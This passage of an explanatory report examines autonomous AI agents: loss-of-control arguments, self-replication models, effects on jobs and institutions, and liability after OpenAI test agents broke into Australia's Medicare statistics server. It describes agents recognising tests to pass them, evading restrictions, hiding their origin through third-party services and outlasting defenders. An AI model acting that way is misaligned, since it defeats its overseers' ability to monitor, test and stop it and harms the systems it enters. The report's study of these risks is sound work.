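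A calculation shows how much depends on whether the agent can recognise a test. Suppose testers believe there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is misaligned. A well-aligned agent always passes. A misaligned one passes if it recognises the test, which happens with probability d, and otherwise fails. After one pass, the chance that the agent is misaligned is

0.1d / (0.1d + 0.9)

If a misaligned agent always recognises a test, d is 1 and passing tells us nothing, so the probability that the agent is misaligned stays at 10 per cent. If it recognises half of all tests, one pass lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. Ten passes would lower it to about 0.01 per cent, provided the agent's chance of recognising each test was independent of the others. But half of all misaligned agents might recognise every test and the other half none, in which case the probability would stay at about 5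 per cent however many tests the agent passed.

The test in the July incident was informative largely because it was unsafe. OpenAI learned what its agents would do with access to a real company because they got it. But the agents misjudged how closely the scoring program was checking them, and hundreds of them revealed their behaviour in writing. Tests can still uncover a great deal about agents that make such mistakes.

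Cohen and colleagues' argument is open to several objections. It concerns agents that plan over long periods far better than people do, and current agents struggle to run a small business for a day. Testers could also make false opportunities realistic enough that an agent cannot tell them from real ones, which would lower d. Researchers could examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, though they can't yet reliably read a model's goals this way. People can also limit what the agent can do. For example, a bank can refuse transfers above a daily limit without knowing whether its payment agent is well aligned.

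These replies work better for today's agents than for the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind. Realistic false opportunities become harder to build as agents improve, and outside limits protect people only while they work. The dilemma is therefore a good reason not to treat a clean test record as proof that a much more capable agent is safe, but a weaker reason to stop work on current agents.

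### Three ways to lose control

The four premises describe an agent that acts against the people who run it. Control could also end if people deliberately release an agent that nobody controls, or if an operator abandons one that keeps running.

The July attack is the strongest evidence of agents acting against their operators. But OpenAI's agents did not set out to stay free, and nobody has documented an agent that left its operator's computers and kept running permanently. There is strong evidence that agents can get round their restrictions, but almost none that they can keep running without their operators.

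Someone can deliberately put an agent beyond anyone's control by telling it to survive and giving up the means of stopping it. The agent doesn't have to be misaligned, because it can be doing what its creator intended. People have already tried to build agents of roughly this kind, including Conway's Automaton, though other companies could still shut it down. Qu and colleagues compare such releases to Bitcoin and the free operating system GNU, open-ended projects that grew beyond their founders.

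Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* calls self-sovereign AI inevitable and argues that neither a ban on open-weight models nor any other regulation will prevent it. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, CNAS, by contrast, wants the United States to lead international efforts to restrict the publication of these models. It also wants new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems.

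The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hyperdimensional may be right that somebody will release such an agent, since it takes only one person with the skill and the wish to do it, but the agent wouldn't necessarily last. Identity checks and better payment controls could reduce how long it runs even if they did not prevent its release. A supplier can stop an agent that depends on a commercial model by closing its account, but not one that runs on an open-weight model. Even that agent needs computers, though, and their owners can turn them off.

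An operator could also lose interest, run out of money or die, and Qu and colleagues point out that an agent able to pay for itself might keep running. This route has the least evidence. The agent Ash left background programs running, but on machines that researchers controlled, and an abandoned agent today would normally stop once nobody paid its server bill.

Qu and colleagues' analysis suggests that complete abandonment may be rare at first. They describe three ways to divide the income of an agent and its copies: each copy keeps everything it earns, all of them share one wallet with the developer, or each pays the developer a share of its surplus. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers profit from them. If so, many early self-funding agents will have a person collecting the money, and investigators may be able to find that person. With a shared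 wallet, the developer could also stop the agents by withdrawing the funds.

CNAS proposes a group of companies and public bodies modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which fought a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. That group was only partly successful, although Hermes calls the worm's defeat the internet's finest hour. It largely prevented the worm's creators from using the infected computers, but many stayed infected for years. Software can therefore persist long after anyone has a use for it, even against organised opposition. Conficker survived on computers whose owners did not know it was there, and it needed very little of their capacity. An agent that runs a large language model needs much more computing power, which is harder to hide and costs somebody money.

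### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that loss of control is unlikely in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. Firms usually try a system on small jobs before trusting it with important ones. A system that misunderstood its goals badly enough to be dangerous would probably fail at the small jobs and never get the important ones. They also argue that safety does not have to come from the model, because people can rely on limited permissions, monitoring, audits and circuit breakers, as they do with other technology that sometimes fails.

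This is a convincing account of how a bank should introduce a payment agent, but it fits less well with what people have done. Many experienced users of Claude Code approve every action automatically. OpenAI restarted its tests after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service. The July agents also obtained access that no institution had granted them. An agent that recognised small jobs as trials could perform them well and misbehave only when more was at stake, which is the problem Cohen and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when someone releases an agent deliberately, because a person who wants an agent to operate outside human control will not make it earn trust first.

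Another objection is that tests of separate abilities don't add up to survival against people who are trying to remove the agent. A simple model of a population shows how much this opposition matters. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate b, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate m. If b is no greater than m, the population is certain to die out eventually. If b is greater, the chance that a population starting with n copies never dies out is

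1 − (m/b)ⁿ

Suppose defenders remove each copy after a month on average, and each copy starts 1.2 new ones a month. A single copy then has about a 17 per cent chance of founding a population that never dies out, and twenty copies have about a 97 per cent chance. If defenders halved the time they needed, they would remove copies faster than new ones started, and even a thousand copies would eventually disappear. Early detection is therefore far more valuable than a strong response later, and a modest improvement in defence can determine whether the population survives.

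The model assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time and that both rates stay the same. But an AI model supplier or a large server company could remove thousands of copies at once. As the copies multiplied, they would also compete for the same work, so each would earn less. Both points favour the sceptics, but the copies could adapt to the defenders, and people might stop searching once the visible copies had gone.

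Running costs also limit replication, because a copy that covers its own expenses can start another only with the money left over. Qu and colleagues cite one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had run continuously at a dollar an hour, it would have had $32 left for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, and one good week does not establish a steady income. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but say there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods.

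Costs limit an agent less if it steals, because someone else pays for the servers it breaks into. The July agents were much better at breaking into servers than any published agent has been at earning money. But theft gives the servers' owners a reason to find and remove the agent.

The warnings are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio led the 2025 International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the article in Science and co-chairs the United Nations panel. Many other experts contributed to both the report and the panel's work, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

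On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about agents available in late 2026. To stay out of human control, an agent would need to run a capable model for months, pay for or keep stealing the resources it needs, and survive people's attempts to remove it. Nobody has documented an agent that did all of this. The sceptics' case is weaker as a forecast because it relies partly on agents earning little and on people working to stop them, and both could change quickly.

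### Observations that would move each side

Sceptics should become more worried if an agent covered all its costs from ordinary customers for six months, with audited accounts and no money from its owner. Sales to people who were just curious about the agent would not count. A team could also try to remove a group of self-copying agents from a sealed network while the agents tried to keep running. Repeated failure to remove them would answer the objection about active opposition. Sceptics should also become more worried if an agent in an ordinary product secretly gathered money or computing power that its task did not require, because nobody could attribute that behaviour to an unusual test.

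People who expect a loss of control would have reason to worry less if capable agents kept declining staged chances to escape that they could not tell from real ones. The same would be true if success on self-replication tasks fell close to zero once testers added defenders and stayed there as models improved, or if a change in training removed the behaviour seen in July and kept working in later, more capable models.

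Some observations should not change either side's view much. An agent that writes about wanting to live may be repeating stories from its training text. Several years without a lasting escape would not establish much either. If the annual chance of one were constant, ten years without any would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that this chance was below about 26 per cent. The chance would probably vary, because both the agents and the defences against them would change over those ten years.

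## What would wide use of autonomous agents do to work and institutions?

Autonomous agents could change people's jobs and weaken their influence over governments even if every agent stayed under its owner's control. Researchers have measured large effects of AI tools on programmers' output. They have also found that young people's employment has fallen behind in jobs where AI can do much of the work, though they disagree about the cause. The possible effects on political power are still a matter of argument, because no society has handed most of its work to agents.

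### More code than finished software

Programmers save small sets of changes as commits, submit groups of commits for colleagues to review and accept through pull requests, and deliver finished versions to users as releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through these stages. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, with agents that work while the developer watches and agents that work alone until they submit a pull request. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

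Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180 per cent. Releases rose by only 30 per cent, and none of that came directly from unattended agents, which cannot publish releases. People may adopt a new tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two products without AI. The long-run effect was close to zero for one and 23 per cent for the other, compared with 109 per cent for supervised agents alone.

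They explain the gap between commits and releases with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces G times as much and people's effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The numbers come from fitting the model to the results for autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula once for each of the five stages from files to releases predicts 9 per cent more releases, compared with a measured increase of 10 per cent. If a tool wrote unlimited code but left every later stage to the same people, the formula would still predict only about 9.5 per cent more releases, because people would still have to check the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, partly because they also help with some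 of the later stages. An agent that reviewed and released its own code could raise output much further, but only by removing the people who now check the code.

More releases do not guarantee more useful software either. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But together, each month's new apps received about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have too little time to find them. Their data also omit most software that companies write for their own use.

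### One company's attempt to double its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double the number of accepted pull requests per person within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

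Part of that increase would have happened anyway, as the whole company changed how it worked. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Using another method, they estimated the average effect of adoption at about 14 per cent, with weak statistical support. Developers also chose when to start, and early adopters were already much more productive than the rest. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

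Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which multiplied by 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Humans reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests before the change and 68 per cent afterwards, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, of which about 99 had none, a roughly ninefold increase.

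The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. This measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects, and also found less human review where there were more signs of automation. The typical gap between AI-written and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared once the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

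### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 per cent fewer workers of that age than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

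Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. The two groups had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for education and is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed.

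Remote work is the main rival explanation. A junior employee may learn less from colleagues who are rarely in the office, and is harder to supervise from a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

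The effects of AI and remote work on employment are hard to separate because both affect largely the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to each and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work can account for 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young American college graduates since 2019. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

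The timing favours remote work as the explanation for how the decline began. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The widening of the Stanford gap from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026 could support the AI explanation, but if firms hire fewer young people every year, the gap in total employment can keep widening even when its cause has stopped growing. The difference between jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it helps with them is better evidence for AI, since remote work doesn't obviously predict it, though that distinction relies on records of how people use one company's model, Claude. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

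### A study of autonomy, not just of AI

None of these employment studies measures autonomous agents. They rate occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, or by how often people use one for it, so they can count an accountant who asks a chatbot for advice and a firm that lets an agent run its accounts as the same exposure. Demirer and colleagues come closer by separating supervised from unattended agents, but people still decided whether to accept the unattended agents' work.

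A better study would start with firms that already use the same agent and require a person to approve its actions. Researchers would randomly choose half of the firms to drop the approval step for certain tasks, with strict limits on what the agent could spend or change. They would then compare hiring, working hours, finished output and serious mistakes over several years. Because both groups would use the same AI, any difference between them would come from removing supervision. The agents would still not be fully autonomous, because of the limits on what they could spend or change.

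The study would have to be large. For about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in junior hiring after one year, researchers would need each group to normally make about 1,500 junior hires a year, assuming that hires are independent events. That is about 500 firms per group if each firm hires three juniors a year. The study would probably need more firms or more years, because a firm's hiring rises and falls with its business and so hires are not fully independent.

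### Losing the skill to supervise

A person who only supervises gets less practice at the work. Suppose the clerk used to process 600 invoices a month, about 30 each working day, and now handles only the ten a month that the agent refers to her. In a year she gets as much practice as she used to get in four days. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people the unusual cases, which need the most skill, while taking away the routine work that maintained it.

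The best field evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This fits a loss of skill or attention, but the study was not a randomised trial, and differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

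AI can also hinder people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers one short task and does little to show whether the gap would last.

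Neither study involved an autonomous agent. The Polish doctors still performed every examination and the developers still took part in the programming, so people who only read an agent's log would get even less practice. But supervising may require different skills from doing the work. A manager who can no longer write code might still be good at deciding what software customers need. Losing the old skills matters most when people are supposed to take over from an agent that fails, or to judge whether its work is correct.

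Fewer junior hires would make the problem worse. Experienced code reviewers usually started by writing code, so a firm that stops hiring beginners may have nobody able to check its agents' work ten years later. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because a competitor may hire the workers it paid to train.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over society without the sudden loss of control that many researchers fear.

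Their argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refuse its orders. These pressures work alongside elections and laws, and sometimes compensate when those fail.

Agents could make governments less dependent on people's work and the taxes they pay on it. For example, a government might collect 80 per cent of its taxes from wages and 20 per cent from company profits. If agents did half of all paid work, and the lost wages became profits taxed at the same rate, wages would provide only 40 per cent. The government would have the same revenue but more reason to listen to the companies that own the agents. Strikes would also do less damage if agents could keep ports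 and tax offices running.

Competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back from using autonomous agents. A firm that kept people in jobs that agents could do faster or at lower cost would lose business to firms that did not, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals. People's loss of influence in one area could also spread to others. For example, companies with more economic power could spend more on lobbying, and AI systems that produce much of the news and entertainment could change what voters want. By the time most people objected, they might have too little influence to reverse the change.

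One of the strongest objections is that people's influence does not depend only on their work. Most pensioners do not have jobs, yet politicians compete for their votes. Courts protect the property of people who produce nothing. People can also own the companies that profit from agents, directly or through pension funds and public investment funds, so they could gain as shareholders some of what they lose as workers. If governments tax those profits and share the proceeds, most people might become richer and keep their political rights.

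Kulveit and colleagues can answer that ownership, voting and law also need support. Today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so both groups have an interest in protecting pensions. Share ownership offers little protection to the many people who own few or no shares. A constitution restrains a government only if judges, officials and soldiers act on it, and agents could replace some of them too. These are reasons not to rely on any one protection, but they don't establish that all three would fail.

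States funded by oil are the closest existing comparison, because they can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Many are undemocratic, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway had elections and independent courts before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that the result depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when its government stops needing people's work. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs people as soldiers and officials.

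The evidence on output suggests that people have some leverage for now, because human review limits how much software reaches users and firms therefore need reviewers. But the company that He and colleagues studied responded to the shortage of human review by giving more of the work to AI, which is the kind of replacement Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their account of how people could lose influence is plausible, but nobody has measured enough of its steps to say how likely the whole process is.

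### Why forecasts are so uncertain

Harm to employment is harder to trace than a break-in. When agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could identify the victim, the date and the servers involved, but there is no such record of a young person who misses out on a first job because a firm never advertised it. The harm is spread over many people, and some of it, such as a shortage of experienced reviewers, would take years to appear. Policy can also change the outcome in the meantime, for example if a government subsidises training or requires a person to review certain decisions. A forecast based on earlier firms may then be wrong even if it was accurate for those firms.

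Researchers also lack a comparison group that agents do not affect. Suppose one firm adopts agents, lowers its prices and hires five more people, while its competitor loses customers and hires five fewer. Comparing the two firms would suggest that agents create ten jobs, although total employment has not changed. The competitor is a poor control because the agents affected it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this problem can affect studies comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, and add that firms may change their hiring because they expect AI to improve.

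### Data and trials that would help

Staggered roll-outs would help with some of these problems. If an employer plans to give agents to 40 offices over two years, it could choose the order at random and compare the offices that have agents with those still waiting. Where a firm's agents affect its competitors, researchers should randomise whole towns or industries and measure total employment in each. This method works only while some places are still waiting, so researchers would have to agree on it with employers before the roll-out begins.

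Better records of how firms use agents would improve studies that cannot randomise. A researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* called for detailed workplace data on AI adoption. For autonomous agents, these data should record whether a person approved each action, watched the work or only saw the result. AI companies hold much of this information and could give it to a neutral body, which would link it to payroll records under strict privacy rules and let researchers analyse the combined data without seeing names.

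Long-term panels, which follow the same people and firms for years, would show whether early effects last. Every six months, researchers could ask a random sample of supervisors to do some of the work without AI, then compare their results with those of colleagues who still do that work regularly. They could also follow young people who missed out on a first job, to see whether they found similar work later or left the field.

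Researchers can watch for the changes that gradual disempowerment predicts, although they cannot randomly choose which countries become less dependent on their citizens. They could track how much tax revenue comes from wages, how many public decisions a person still makes or reviews, who owns the companies that run the agents, and how often voters get policies that those companies oppose. The argument would gain support if the share of taxes from wages fell and governments also became less responsive to voters, and if this happened most where agents had replaced the most work. A fall in that share alone would not show that people had lost influence.

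## Who answers for an agent's acts, and what do present rules require?

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions that it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. To answer it, an agent running on the model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance system. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

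### From the break-in to the hearing

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent broke in early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

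OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff instead of ministers.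 OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting such incidents was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

The hearing established why the notice was late and that no Australian rule had set a deadline. Most of what the public knows about the break-in still comes from OpenAI, because the government has published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings.

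Prosecuting someone over an AI agent's break-in would be difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), points to the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. This offence requires intention or knowledge, which an AI agent cannot hold because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge, even if nobody there foresaw the break-in.

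HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court has examined whether the agent broke the law.

### Four possible defendants

OpenAI trained the model, built the agent, chose the task and ran the test, so it was the only company to blame. In ordinary use, these roles usually belong to different parties. Suppose the forged letter from the earlier example leads the payment agent to send €7,000 to a fraudster. The model's developer trained it in a way that left it unable to detect this forgery. The agent's developer wrote software that treated an old supplier with a new bank account as a known payee. The firm that deployed the agent switched off the approval step. The clerk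 who used it told it to clear the inbox before the weekend. None of these four parties chose to make the transfer, and each can blame the others.

Under its contract, the firm normally still owes the real supplier €7,000, because paying somebody else does not cancel the debt. Whether it can recover the money from either developer depends first on that developer's terms of service, which often limit what a customer can claim. Anyone who never agreed to those terms must rely on general law.

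### Agency law

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it. For contracts, this makes it fairly clear that the user is responsible. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the payment agent orders 40 office chairs instead of four, the firm will probably have to accept them unless the seller should have recognised the mistake.

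Courts have also rejected attempts to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The losing side argued that the contract was void because the other side knew about the mistake. Since no person had made the trades, the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and afterwards. That approach suited a program that always gave the same output for the same input. It would reveal much less about a language model, because the people who train it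 write no rule that produces a given trade.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. The agent may have information its principal lacks, such as signs that an invoice was doubtful. It needs discretion, because nobody can write instructions for every case. It may also serve someone else's interests, for example by favouring a supplier that pays the agent's developer. Employers manage such problems with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that these methods may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. He proposes building the law around liability, visibility into what agents do, and the inclusion of other people's interests as well as the user's.

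Courts could also apply to AI agents the rule that employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs the employer forbade. The comparison fits the Medicare agent, which was doing its assigned work by a forbidden method. However, the rule normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and the law does not regard software as capable of carelessness or dishonesty. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin suggest using objective standards that do not depend on the software's state of mind. A court could then ask whether the agent's conduct would have been unreasonable for a person.

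### Negligence

Negligence law asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable harm. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

Suppose the firm processes 7,200 invoices a year, approval costs €12,000 a year and prevents 80 per cent of serious errors, and each serious error costs outsiders €5,000. If the agent makes a serious error on one invoice in 2,000, approval prevents €14,400 of harm a year, so removing it is careless. If the rate is one in 10,000, approval prevents only €2,880 of harm a year, and removing it may be reasonable. Whether removing approval is careless therefore depends on an error rate that the firm probably cannot measure well enough.

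Foreseeability is becoming easier to prove. Around 26 May, more than three weeks before the Medicare break-in, an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access by its agents. A claimant could use this to argue that OpenAI should have expected trouble, though not necessarily this break-in. After the summer's incidents, other developers will also find it harder to claim that nobody could have known. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were careless or that the harm was foreseeable.

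A claimant must also show a loss that the law compensates. The Medicare break-in seems to have caused little loss beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and courts in many countries restrict claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. Damages for negligence can therefore be small even when the incident was a serious warning. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages in such cases, based on the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Setting them would be difficult because a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

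### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale. The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so an injured person could sue both the model's developer and the agent's developer.

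The directive also helps claimants who cannot find out how a product works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product is defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

These rules would do little for a business whose payment agent transfers €7,000 to a fraudster. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The business's loss is purely financial. The directive is much better suited to a case where an agent deletes someone's family photographs.

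It also covers manufacturers, not firms that only use a product. A firm probably wouldn't become a manufacturer by switching off the approval step through an ordinary setting. It applies only to products that somebody has put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude an internal test like the one that reached Medicare.

Deciding what counts as a defect will also be difficult, because it is much less clear how much safety people can expect from an agent that can attempt almost anything on a computer than from a kettle. In most EU countries, a developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The European Commission proposed a second law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

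### What would an insurer charge?

Insurance could compensate victims even when a small deployer has no money. It could also reward caution, since an insurer might charge less for an agent with a spending cap. To set a price, however, the insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are.

Suppose an insurer has covered 500 firms for a year without a claim. By the rule of three, the annual chance of a claim could be as high as 0.6 per cent per firm. If a claim costs €2 million, the expected annual loss per firm is anywhere from almost nothing to €12,000. New model versions also make last year's claims a poor guide to next year's.

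Insurers need much more capital when many policyholders can suffer the same failure at once. Take 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a €50,000 claim. The expected cost is €500 per policy. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the claims are independent, the insurer must be able to pay about 19 of them, or €950,000. If all the firms use one model and fail together, it must be able to pay all 1,000, or €50 million. The insurer has to charge for tying up that capital, so cover could cost far more than €500 even if everyone agrees on the failure rate.

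In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. But since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Policies with low limits are easier to sell, though they leave the largest losses with victims or the state. If governments made insurance compulsory before insurers could price it, they might in effect ban some agents unintentionally.

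### Tracing an action to a person

Liability is little help to a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. Services Australia needed OpenAI's help even to learn that there had been a break-in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes shared systems outside the agents that could attribute actions, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

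Three things matter most for responsibility. The first is an identifier that stays with an agent, like a car's number plate, and points to information such as its developer and version. A website could then contact the right company when an agent misbehaves. Chan and colleagues also describe linking the identifier to a person or company that accepts responsibility. Without this link, an investigator might learn which software caused the harm but not who ran it.

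The second is a record of who authorised what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending to AI agents the systems that already let people log in to one website through another. The payment agent could carry a digitally signed permit stating that the firm allows it to pay known suppliers up to €10,000 each until 31 December. The bank would check the permit before every transfer. If the agent passed work to a subagent, the subagent's permit could not allow more than the agent's own. After a wrong payment, an investigator could tell whether the firm had authorised it or the agent had exceeded its permission.

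An agent that breaks rules may also hide its identity. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's agents collected figures from another Australian health website through third-party browsing and download services, which can conceal where a request comes from. The developer's network should therefore attach the identifier to all outgoing traffic, so that the agent cannot remove it. Someone who deliberately releases an agent can still leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse visitors without one, but that would also block many harmless programs.

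The third is a reporting channel that reaches someone who can act. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and officials then took more than a week to pass the news upwards. A shared channel could give each report a case number, send it to the affected organisation and the regulator at the same time, and require updates when the facts change. The mistaken statement about credentials is a reason to require updates, but not to delay the first notice. After OpenAI changed its practice, it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC.

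### Costs to privacy and small developers

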